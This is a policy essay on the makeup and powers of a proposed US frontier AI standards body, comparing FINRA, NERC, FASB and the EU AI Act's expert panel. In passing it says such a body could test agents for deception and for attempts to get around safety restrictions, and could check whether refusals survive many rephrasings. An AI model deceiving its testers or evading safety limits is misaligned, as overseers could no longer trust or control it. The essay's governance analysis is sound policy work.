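# Who should sit on the board of a frontier AI standards body: independent experts, open-source representatives and industry

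## What a frontier AI standards body is and why its membership is disputed

A frontier AI standards body writes the tests and rules that the most capable AI models, or the companies building them, have to meet. Some also run the tests or penalise companies that fail them. The idea of a US body gained ground in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for one in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would examine powerful models before their release, including those of his own company. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, without government oversight, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

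Few people in the industry now argue against having rules at all. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote in September that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Gomez had also accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). The dispute centres on the board because, in most proposals, the board approves the rules. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, thought the board's make-up might matter more than any other design choice.

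### Standards bodies, self-regulatory organisations and supervisors

An ordinary standards body publishes documents that companies may adopt or ignore. Most of the American proposals of 2026 call for something stronger, a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for that industry. A government agency usually supervises the SRO, approves its rules, and can overrule or sanction it.

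The usual model for a frontier AI standards body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), an earlier article by Mark Thomas, describes how FINRA works. A brokerage firm must join FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 firms belong. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as large as the SEC's. When FINRA makes a minor change to a rule, the change takes effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. A full rewrite must first go through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations, and penalties range from fines to a permanent bar from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the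 SEC, and finally to a federal court.

Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. In each, membership is compulsory, industry pays, and a public agency can direct or veto what the private body does. An SRO's board therefore shares its authority with the agency that supervises it, and its share can change over time. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described how the SEC gradually took over decisions that once belonged to the private regulators.

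Thomas expected an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, far fewer than FINRA has, each with far more political and cultural influence than a typical brokerage firm. An industry member of FINRA's board can plausibly speak for a whole class of firms, but with only a dozen members, an industry seat is much closer to one company's seat, and the body may be reviewing that company's next model. Thomas also saw an advantage in the small number, since the public and the supervisor can watch twelve companies more closely than three thousand.

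### "Frontier" and "open-weight"

A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence, and a frontier developer is a company or group that builds one, but definitions differ on which models and developers qualify. The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Thomas would begin with models trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more, a level that only a handful of models had reached by July 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) also starts with that figure but calls for a quick move to testing what models can do, such as whether they give real help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, set the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP, but included only developers that also earn more than $500 million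 a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Hassabis would use scores on a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, instead of compute.

The threshold determines which companies must follow the rules and, in an SRO, which companies are members and can vote on the rules. Thomas warned that established companies have an interest in setting the threshold to suit themselves, and therefore gave the decision to the supervisor. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body chooses the benchmarks itself, so its board would help decide which companies it oversees.

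An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. People often call such models "open-source", although strictly, that term also requires the code and information needed to rebuild the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid connection. The difference affects what a standards body can do, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after a bad test result, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

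### What Hassabis proposed

In an essay published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis suggested that the United States create either a public-private partnership with federal oversight or a self-regulatory organization (SRO), much like FINRA. Industry would probably provide most of the money. He wanted a large budget because the body would have to attract world-class technical staff and because large-scale testing needs a great deal of computing power.

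The body would write the test procedures and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on tests that involved national security. It would set the benchmark scores that make a model "Frontier-class" and revise them as the technology improved. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these developers to publish technical details of their models, keep their own systems secure, vet key personnel and pay for enough safety research.

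At first, developers would share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the testing had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis did not say who would decide when the testing had met that standard. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas. The body could also check agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety restrictions. It would update its tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later it would build its own tests and keep them secret so that companies could not tune their models to them.

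Hassabis said the body could go beyond testing and coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier developers if the risks became serious enough. Under his proposal, the rules would apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. Models below the threshold, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

He described the board in a single clause, saying the body would have FINRA's general form, "with a board that includes independent leading technical experts and open-source representatives". He did not specify the number of seats or the method of appointment, promise independent members a majority, or mention seats for industry. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that the AI companies would "presumably" have representatives too, which is a fair guess about a body modeled on FINRA.

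Hassabis gave more detail in an interview with Axios published the same day. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he had in mind a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and other experts with strong credentials, alongside industry, government and open-source representatives. Later discussion often treats all this as part of the proposal, but the independent majority and the industry and government seats come from a reporter's paraphrase. In his own text, Hassabis committed himself only to experts and open-source representatives.

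Google's white paper, published three weeks before the essay by its AI chief, Hassabis, proposes a board of independent directors and industry representatives, with no seats for open-source developers. The essay names open source but leaves out industry. Hassabis wrote in a personal capacity, and perhaps neither text was meant as a complete list. These documents offer very little guidance on who should sit on the board.

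### The proposals from April to September 2026

Thomas argued for an AI SRO on 29 April 2026, while he was a student at Harvard Law School. He wanted Congress to create a supervisor and require frontier developers to join the SRO. The supervisor would recognise the Frontier Model Forum, an association to which almost all the leading US developers already belonged, as the SRO. The board would have one seat for each member company, plus independent directors approved by the supervisor. By July he had replaced the individual company seats with seats for industry members elected jointly by the companies.

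Three companies published federal frameworks in June. OpenAI published first, on 2 June, followed by Anthropic, whose framework came with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Google's white paper, published on 25 June, adopted the SRO structure under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) and linked to Thomas's April article. Meanwhile, the US government was improvising. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the episode was "a bit of a wake-up call", and he wanted the new body operating before the end of the year.

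People who seldom agree praised his essay. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who generally opposes tech regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for voluntary testing but wanted independent audits and a precise timetable for making testing compulsory. Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan and that the White House was reviewing it. Kahn noted that under that plan the SEC would supervise the body, as it does FINRA.

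The federal route then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies carried on without it. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. By September, the plan no longer included the supervisor it had in July. The supervisor is the main outside check on an SRO's board, so board membership matters much more without one.

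### Three chief executives, three models

The heads of the three companies had each compared their preferred regulator to an existing institution, and the comparisons imply quite different amounts of work for the board.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Either a public agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing. The state would make the final decision in both cases, so the membership of any private board would matter less and the independence of the evaluators more. Anthropic's framework accordingly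 calls for evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer they examine. On the power to block releases, the framework is more tentative than Amodei's essay and sets out a range of options for lawmakers.

Hassabis's FINRA-style body puts a private board between the companies and the government. Thomas gave a reason for this arrangement that is specific to the United States, where the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. An agency's formal independence therefore no longer protects it from political pressure, but the president cannot dismiss the board of a private non-profit. If he is right, the board has to provide the independence once expected of an agency, which a board full of company nominees could not do.

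Altman told a summit in February that the world may need "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes), according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator*. In July he proposed an international forum under US leadership that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give compliant countries and companies access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that government representatives and independent technical experts would take part, along with others it does not name.

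For the United States, his company had asked for something milder than Amodei's agency. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the Commerce Department, and eventually making its evaluations compulsory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release. OpenAI also insisted there that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. This position is hard to reconcile with the plan OpenAI joined in September, although all three companies had first wanted federal oversight.

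### Legitimacy and technical quality

Legitimacy and technical quality are two useful criteria for judging a proposed board. Legitimacy means that those who must follow the body's decisions, and those affected by them, accept the decisions as rightful. Technical quality is how well the body's tests and rules measure and reduce the risks they target, and how quickly the body corrects tests and rules that fail.

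The body's legitimacy depends on several groups that want different things. Frontier developers have to hand over unreleased models and may one day have to accept a refusal. Smaller companies such as Cohere fear rules that entrench their larger rivals. Governments can turn a private standard into a legal duty or decline to recognise it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expected allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards.

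Open-source developers would be subject to the rules as soon as their models reached the frontier, but they rarely have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that large companies have. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* pointed to this imbalance and to the fear of capture, where a body serves some or all of the companies it oversees instead of the public.

The public is the largest audience and has had the least say. Thomas cited a finding that 80 per cent of US adults want government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, objected that American AI governance was taking shape through executive power and company blueprints, "with no treaty, no charter, and no vote". Senator Bernie Sanders rejected voluntary industry standards and asked for binding international rules. No choice of board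 members would satisfy that demand, because he objects to the kind of body.

Technical quality is hard to secure because the science of testing frontier models is unsettled. Nguyen and colleagues listed several problems: models outgrow the benchmarks, testers don't report the uncertainty in their results, and a certificate means little if the system changes the next day. The people best able to fix these problems increasingly work for the companies that build the models. A board may approve poor tests if it keeps all of them at a distance, but relying on them invites suspicion that the companies have captured it.

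A standards body can also improve or decline on both measures together. Developers will not respect a rule that their engineers know to be useless, and if they distrust the body, it may not get the access to models that it needs for good testing. Companies currently grant that access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

Hassabis suggested Turing Award winners. Famous scientists with no ties to the companies would probably improve the body's standing with the public and with foreign governments, who could recognise their names and trust their judgement. Thomas doubted that they were the right people for the work. In his design, the technical staff draft the rules and design the tests, a separate enforcement staff runs the tests and audits, and the board approves rules and settles disputes. The board's work calls for fluency in AI, but also for political sense and practice in challenging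 powerful organisations, a profile he thought closer to an activist investor than to an eminent academic. A board of laureates without those skills could be widely respected and still approve a weak testing programme.

Thomas based his argument on the job description and gave no evidence of how either kind of board has performed. His conclusion also holds only if the board leaves the science to its staff. If the members had to decide whether a test for deception measures anything real, the laureates would seem a much better choice.

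## First step: decide what the board itself will decide

Whoever designs the standards body should decide what powers the board will have before deciding who sits on it, because the same person, such as a Turing Award winner, can suit one task and not another. Conflicts of interest also depend on the task. An OpenAI engineer contributes useful knowledge by commenting on a draft cyberattack test, but Google has good reason to object if the same engineer can vote on the release of Google's next model.

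The board's workload also matters. A board that meets a few times a year and has to approve each of Hassabis's quarterly test updates will either delay them or approve them with little scrutiny.

### Facts, values and interests

Most decisions facing a frontier AI body mix questions of fact, value judgements and competing interests, so it often helps to split them. Whether a given test detects if a model can help someone build a biological weapon is a question of fact, which evidence can settle, at least in principle. Expertise gives someone a special claim to answer only questions of this kind. How much of that risk to accept in return for a useful model is a value judgement that evidence cannot settle, and the people who make it should at least not profit from the answer. Some questions are mainly about competing interests, because the outcome will move money or influence from one company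 to another. Every side should be heard on these, but none should cast the deciding vote.

Defining "frontier" is mostly a matter of competing interests. Experts can say whether training compute or benchmark scores better predict danger, but established companies would gain from setting the threshold themselves. The supervisor should set it, as Thomas proposed, with technical advice from the body. He would also let the supervisor designate individual developers that had plainly arranged their business to stay outside the threshold.

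Choosing which dangers to test for is a value judgement that comes before writing the tests. Nguyen and colleagues warned that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The board should approve the list of dangers and the level of risk it will accept. Designing the tests is technical work for the staff, who should be free to issue new versions without a board vote as long as the danger and the accepted level of risk stay the same.

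No board member needs to help run the tests. Thomas separates the staff who run them from those who design them, which is a sensible precaution because people are slow to find fault with their own designs. The board should also stay out to keep the tests secret, since an industry member who had seen them could help one company prepare. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three levels of disclosure for test results: public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. Industry members should see only the public ratings of their rivals' models.

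Once the board has set a limit, whether a model passes is usually a question of fact that the testing staff can answer. Borderline results are harder because someone must decide how cautious to be when the measurement is uncertain. Under Thomas's plan, the staff and the developer would first try to agree on a remedy. Formal rulings would be rare, and appeals would go first to the board and then outside the body, as at FINRA. Only independent members should hear the board's appeals, since an industry member will usually work for the developer involved or one of its competitors.

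Punishment raises the same problem. Thomas expected companies to favour enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. But with only a dozen members, they might be just as likely to treat one another leniently, knowing that they will be examined too. He would leave lighter measures, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, to the SRO and reserve suspensions and substantial fines mainly for the supervisor.

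The budget is a matter of interests, because a company that dislikes strict testing can weaken the testing by keeping the body underfunded. Thomas wanted the body to set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval, and the law to set a minimum and maximum for the charge that funds it.

Whether to slow development, a possibility Hassabis raises, is the decision least suited to a private board. Experts can report that a danger is growing, but society as a whole should weigh it against the benefits of faster progress. The companies also have conflicting interests, since a leading developer may welcome a freeze that preserves its position. Competitors who agree to hold back products also risk breaking antitrust law, and Thomas wanted Congress to exempt safety coordination from it. The supervisor should make this decision, on a public recommendation from the board. A president who controls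 the supervisor might reject the recommendation for political reasons, but requiring the supervisor to answer the board publicly would at least expose the refusal.

### One board over expert staff

Thomas's arrangement, a single board over expert staff, is the simplest of those on offer. When a rule fails, everyone knows who approved it.

The board's independence would still depend on the quality of the drafts it received. Thomas wanted companies to lend engineers to the technical committees that draft rules, where they would work alongside permanent staff loyal to the SRO. The engineers would keep the body's knowledge current, but they would also bring their employers' assumptions into the text. Board members who could not follow the technical argument would be unlikely to notice those assumptions. This is a reason to include at least a few strong scientists, even on a board that leaves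 the drafting to others.

The same board would also hear disputes about rules it had approved, and it may be reluctant to admit that a rule was badly made. Appeals to the supervisor and the courts partly remedy this, but they are slow for a developer waiting to release a model.

Thomas also worried that a board that controls its own agenda might take the easiest course, which is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. He would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself. This combines the powers of two existing supervisors. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can order the electricity industry's SRO to propose a standard but, according to Thomas, cannot impose consequences for a poor response. The SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the SROs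 it oversees.

### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, would divide the work among institutions with separate funding. One part would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without money from AI companies. The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Evaluators in governments, universities and non-profits would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that RAND, a research institution with long experience of classified security work, coordinate these evaluators jointly with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

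They called this separation the answer to "what board composition alone has never delivered". Their main evidence was the credit-rating industry, where agencies took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also cited worries about "composition drift" at FINRA, where independent members' ties and interests can change while the seat count stays the same. These examples show that a respectable board can coexist with bad incentives, but proving "never" would require comparing many boards.

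The separation would make some seats much easier to fill. Company engineers could dominate the board of the organisation that maintains the testing tools, because that organisation wouldn't decide what counts as safe or which models pass. The specification body would need to be the most independent.

The three institutions would also compete for the few specialists who can test frontier models, and the authors noted that no institution had yet done such testing at scale. Because evaluators need access to the models, the authors wanted agreements lasting several years that tied the companies' money to access, including access to systems in internal use. They did not say where the neutral money would come from. They also did not say who would decide whether a developer could release a model after a bad result, so a designer who adopts their plan still has to assign that decision.

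### Experts and interests in separate bodies: the EU

The European Union's AI Act separates independent experts from interest groups and gives the final decision to the European Commission. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

Article 68 of the Act establishes the scientific panel, and Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how it works. The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Each country in the EU or the associated European trade area has one to three experts, and at least 80 per cent of members must come from those countries. Members publish declarations of interest and may not take instructions from anyone. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen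 AI Office* reports that they also may not work for or have a contract with a model provider during their term.

The panel advises on tests and on which models pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP does. By a simple majority, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. The alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to seek information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. The experts can therefore reliably raise an alarm, but a public authority has to decide how to respond.

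Interest groups sit on the advisory forum set up by Article 67. Its members come from universities, civil society and industry, including small companies, and they too serve two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the European standardisation bodies have permanent places. Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts* (2026) reports that the forum has 174 members. A group that large can collect opinions but would struggle to decide anything, though this matters less because it only advises.

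The Commission appointed both bodies on 1 June 2026, almost nine months after applications for the panel closed. It is too early to tell whether the experts' alerts will change what developers do.

The EU had already separated experts from interested parties when it produced its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose models can meet the AI Act's requirements. The AI Office appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. Companies, civil society groups and others commented on successive drafts before the Code was published in July 2025. Developers had plenty of opportunity to influence the chairs but had no vote.

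An American SRO could copy this arrangement if it had a supervisor to receive the experts' advice. Without one, its own board would have to act on their warnings.

### NERC: independent trustees and industry ballots

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the SRO that writes reliability standards for the power grid, is the fullest existing example of divided powers. Federal law requires it to be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving them fair representation in choosing its directors. FERC supervises NERC and must approve its standards before they become mandatory in the United States. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) lists twelve trustees, including the chief executive, and contains a proposal to reduce the board to eleven.

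Industry's main power is its vote on draft standards. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper by a task force reviewing the system, describes the process. Anyone may propose a standard. A Standards Committee decides whether to proceed and appoints a drafting team, which relies heavily on industry volunteers. The first draft is open for comment for at least 45 days, and voting takes place in the last ten days.

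The voters fall into ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large and small electricity customers, and governments. NERC averages the segments' shares of yes votes so that a crowded segment cannot outvote the others. At least 75 per cent of those who signed up for the ballot must respond, and the average must reach two-thirds. If a draft falls short, the team usually revises it and tries again. A successful draft goes to the trustees for adoption and then to FERC.

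Technical experts report to the trustees through their own body, the Reliability and Security Technical Committee. Sectors of the industry and its customers elect some members, others sit at large, and the trustees make the appointments. In 2026 the members included utility engineers, an official from New Jersey's consumer advocate and a Google employee representing large electricity customers. The committee reports to the trustees twice a year, and one trustee is its liaison.

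Thomas proposed a similar committee of safety officers from the AI companies, which could warn the board directly about new risks. These officers would often be the first to see a problem. But they would all depend on a developer for a salary, whereas NERC's committee also includes customers and state officials. Thomas suggested that the SRO license safety officers, which would give them a credential they could take to another employer. Adding outside experts to the committee would give the board a second source of warnings.

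NERC's ballots have often been slow. In December 2022, after attacks on electricity substations increased, FERC told NERC to evaluate its physical security standard. The first draft of a revision won 11.67 per cent approval in 2024. The second and third drafts received 47.37 and 57.27 per cent, and the fourth passed the threshold in May 2026 with 79.21 per cent.

A firm deadline seems to help. In June 2025 FERC gave NERC about a year to extend its rules on monitoring computer networks, and the new standard passed its final ballot the following March. NERC moved faster on data centres, whose sudden disconnections can disturb the grid. FERC ordered mandatory standards in July 2026 (Patel 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft had passed its final ballot by mid-October (Walton 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*),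 and NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC had a head start because it had studied these disconnections since 2022, but a few months from order to filing is still quick for an organisation that had spent years on substations.

Sometimes the trustees have had to act without the voters' agreement. In 2024 the ballot process failed to produce standards that FERC had ordered on two urgent problems, cold weather and some solar and wind generators dropping out during disturbances. The trustees completed both standards under a special power they had held for more than a decade but never used. In April 2026 they also approved an alert listing essential actions for grid companies that connect large data centres, well before the mandatory standards were ready.

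These cases qualify the claim by Nguyen and colleagues about board composition. Independent trustees made a difference, since a board of utility executives would have had less reason to override the utilities' votes. But in 2024 the trustees also had a special legal power and an order from their supervisor, and independent members without either might have waited for another ballot.

There is less evidence about the quality of NERC's standards, and some of it is unfavorable. A report in November 2020 recommended changes after several large losses of solar power. NERC then found that its reporting rule would miss such events because its thresholds were suited to conventional power plants. The correction did not reach the trustees until June 2026. The old physical security standard had also let companies assess risk so inconsistently that NERC could not rely on them to identify the most critical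 sites.

Industry votes do not always weaken a standard. During work on the physical security revision, some commenters wanted companies with no critical sites to repeat their assessments every five years instead of every three, but the drafters kept the three-year interval. Many respondents to NERC's 2025 survey also defended repeated ballots as a way to refine the text. But the task force also noted that membership of the voting body fell by 15 per cent between 2017 and 2024, that segments for electricity customers remained short of voters, and that some people voted no without reading the draft.

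In February 2026 the trustees accepted a plan to replace much of this system. The technical committee would examine proposals before drafting began, and NERC would abolish the Standards Committee. NERC would also set priorities twice a year and have a faster route for urgent standards (Mitchell, 2026, *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*). Curry’s *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* reports that a body of around 24 members would replace the large ballot pool, and that some utilities feared a loss of quality and of varied opinion. NERC scheduled an industry ballot on the new rules for 16 to 26 October, according to the regional reliability organisation Texas RE (2026). The trustees expect to consider the rules in spring 2027.

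The Western Interconnection Regional Advisory Body (WIRAB), which represents western states and provinces, supported reform but warned that "procedural efficiency is not itself a reliability outcome". WIRAB (2026) asked NERC to measure whether the new process produced better standards as well as faster ones. A frontier AI body should do the same from the start, for example by recording how often its tests miss a danger that later appears in use.

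The independent trustees and the technical committee are the parts of NERC most worth copying. The industry ballot would work badly for frontier AI because, with a dozen developers, it would come close to giving the companies a veto. Even the pace of NERC's faster projects would be slow for tests that need quarterly updates. Published comments with written replies would give the drafters much of the practical knowledge that a ballot provides.

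### Assigning the decisions

The assignments below assume that a supervisor exists. The companies' September plan, which The Information reported, does not include one, so the founders would have to find another outside authority to make the supervisor's decisions or leave them to the board.

| Decision | Who should take it | What goes wrong if others take it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining "frontier" | Supervisor, with advice from the technical committee | A board with industry members can exempt their companies or burden their challengers |
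| Choosing the dangers to test for and the acceptable risk | Board, after public comment | Staff or scientists make a public value judgement without a mandate; companies choose limits they already meet |
| Designing and updating tests | Technical staff, with advice from the committee | A board delays updates or approves tests it does not understand |
| Running tests | Separate testing staff or outside evaluators | Industry members learn secret tests and rivals' results; designers overlook flaws in their own work |
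| Passing or failing a model | Testing staff, with appeals to independent board members | Competitors vote on one another's releases |
| Punishing breaches | Enforcement staff for lighter measures, with appeals to independent board members; supervisor for suspensions and large fines | A full board punishes rivals or trades leniency; a supervisor acting alone lacks the staff to pursue smaller breaches |
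| Setting the budget | Board, with the supervisor's approval and limits in law | Companies starve the body of money; a board without limits lets costs grow unchecked |
| Calling for a slowdown | Supervisor, on the board's public recommendation after a warning from the technical committee | A private board risks acting as a cartel; a supervisor without expert warnings acts too late |

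## Choosing independent technical experts and checking that they are independent

Independent members would hear appeals over models that failed the body's tests and help choose which dangers it tests for. Some of them need enough technical knowledge to notice when a developer's evidence is weak. Finding people who have that knowledge and no stake in the body's decisions may be its hardest recruitment task.

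### What independent experts add

A developer usually designs many of its own safety tests, decides which results to publish and has a product waiting for release. An outside expert can ask about tests missing from the developer's report, or whether a model that refused a dangerous request would still refuse after a hundred rephrasings. Company engineers can ask the same questions, but they have to persuade a manager who wants to release the product.

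Independent experts can find vulnerabilities in AI models, but they need time, money and access to the models as well as talent. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing office. They list none found by CAISI, its American counterpart, although CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, which probably explains much of the difference.

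People are also more likely to believe an expert who gains nothing from the answer. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before any of his equity would have vested, and warned that AI could end humanity. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the equity doesn't make his warning correct, but it removes one reason to doubt his sincerity. A board needs the same kind of credibility, whether it clears a model or blocks one against its developer's wishes.

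### Why they are hard to find

Much of the relevant experience exists only inside the companies, because few other organisations can afford to train a frontier model. Thomas estimated that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Governments therefore recruit former company staff too. For example, Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led alignment research at OpenAI. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) credits industry professionals with "unparalleled information on AI capabilities and risks", but recommends keeping current company staff off the panel's main expert committee.

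Knowledge of frontier models also goes out of date quickly. British officials considered this when Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, wanted to become an adviser to Anthropic. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, they judged that 14 months out of office had probably made his inside information less current, though it was hard to show that all of it was obsolete. The delay was reassuring in Sunak's case, but a standards body that waits as long to hire a former company engineer gets someone who is less useful as well as less tied to the company.

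Experts outside the companies also have funders. Many non-profits that study AI risk depend on a few foundations, some of which have firm views on how governments should regulate AI. In an article on CAISI, Transformer credits an idea to an executive at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder. A board should expect its members to disclose such ties too.

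Strong opinions are a lesser problem. Anyone who has studied frontier AI for years will have some, and a board of people with none would know very little. Asking candidates which of their published views they have changed, and on what evidence, is more useful than excluding them for having strong views.

### How FINRA defines a public governor

FINRA calls an independent board member a "public governor" and defines the role mostly by exclusion. Under FINRA's *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS*, a public governor must not be an industry governor or the organisation's chief executive, and must have "no material business relationship" with a brokerage firm or a registered self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An industry governor is anyone who is, or was in the past year, an officer, employee or controlling person of a brokerage firm. The category also includes a firm's directors, except its independent ones,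 and anyone who has worked for or advised an SRO in the past year. Under the by-laws, anyone with 20 per cent or more of a firm's voting stock is presumed to control it.

These rules would leave several gaps if an AI body copied them with "frontier developer" in place of "broker or dealer". An engineer could leave OpenAI and qualify as independent a little over a year later, even with shares worth millions of dollars, because that would be far below 20 per cent of the company. An independent director of Anthropic would not automatically count as an industry member either. Both decisions would depend on the meaning of "material business relationship", which the by-laws don't define.

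In *FINRA Governance Review*, Stoltmann and Edwards showed how loosely that phrase can be applied. They wrote for an association of lawyers who represent investors, so they were not neutral, but their main example is hard to dismiss. William Heyman, FINRA's chairman when they wrote, first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. The predecessor reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and as "public" in 2006, although he had worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned at least 75 per cent of a FINRA member firm. Stoltmann and Edwards saw no clear reason for the change to "public".

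Other organisations define some ties with numerical thresholds, which can be arbitrary but leave less room for interpretation than the word "material". The by-laws of Nasdaq, the stock exchange company, treat certain professional services to people at brokerage firms as a tie if the services bring in 20 per cent or more of a director's professional revenue, or of the gross revenue of the director's firm. They also cover jobs and consulting work with Nasdaq or FINRA over the past three years, instead of one.

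Someone outside the board also has to check members' answers. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, reported that the SEC had periodically checked whether FINRA's board had the required mix of members. The SEC had not examined conflicts of interest or recusals, according to Stoltmann and Edwards. An AI body could have an outside auditor compare members' declarations each year with their brokerage statements, contracts and grant records, and publish a summary. Checking only at appointment would miss composition drift, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

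### How FASB separates members from their former employers

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body that writes the accounting rules for US companies, has a stricter arrangement. Its seven members work full time and must cut their ties with the firms or institutions they came from. A separate foundation appoints them and raises money for the board.

In 1973, FASB replaced the Accounting Principles Board, a committee of the accountants' professional association. The old board's members were part-time volunteers, and most kept their jobs at accounting firms or elsewhere. The firms' clients had to follow the board's rules, and critics doubted that members could vote freely against an accounting treatment a large client wanted. Critics also complained that the board was slow. In 1972, a study group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, had recommended a smaller,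 full-time, paid board.

Serving full time would keep independent experts from falling behind the companies, which is one objection to appointing them. A full-time member could read the results of tests on unreleased models every week and might be better informed than a professor who sees only public versions. But the member would have to give up a research career, and perhaps a very large salary. The body could pay well, since industry would fund it, but it could not match the shares a successful developer offers. It might be sensible for only the technical experts to serve full time and the other members part time.

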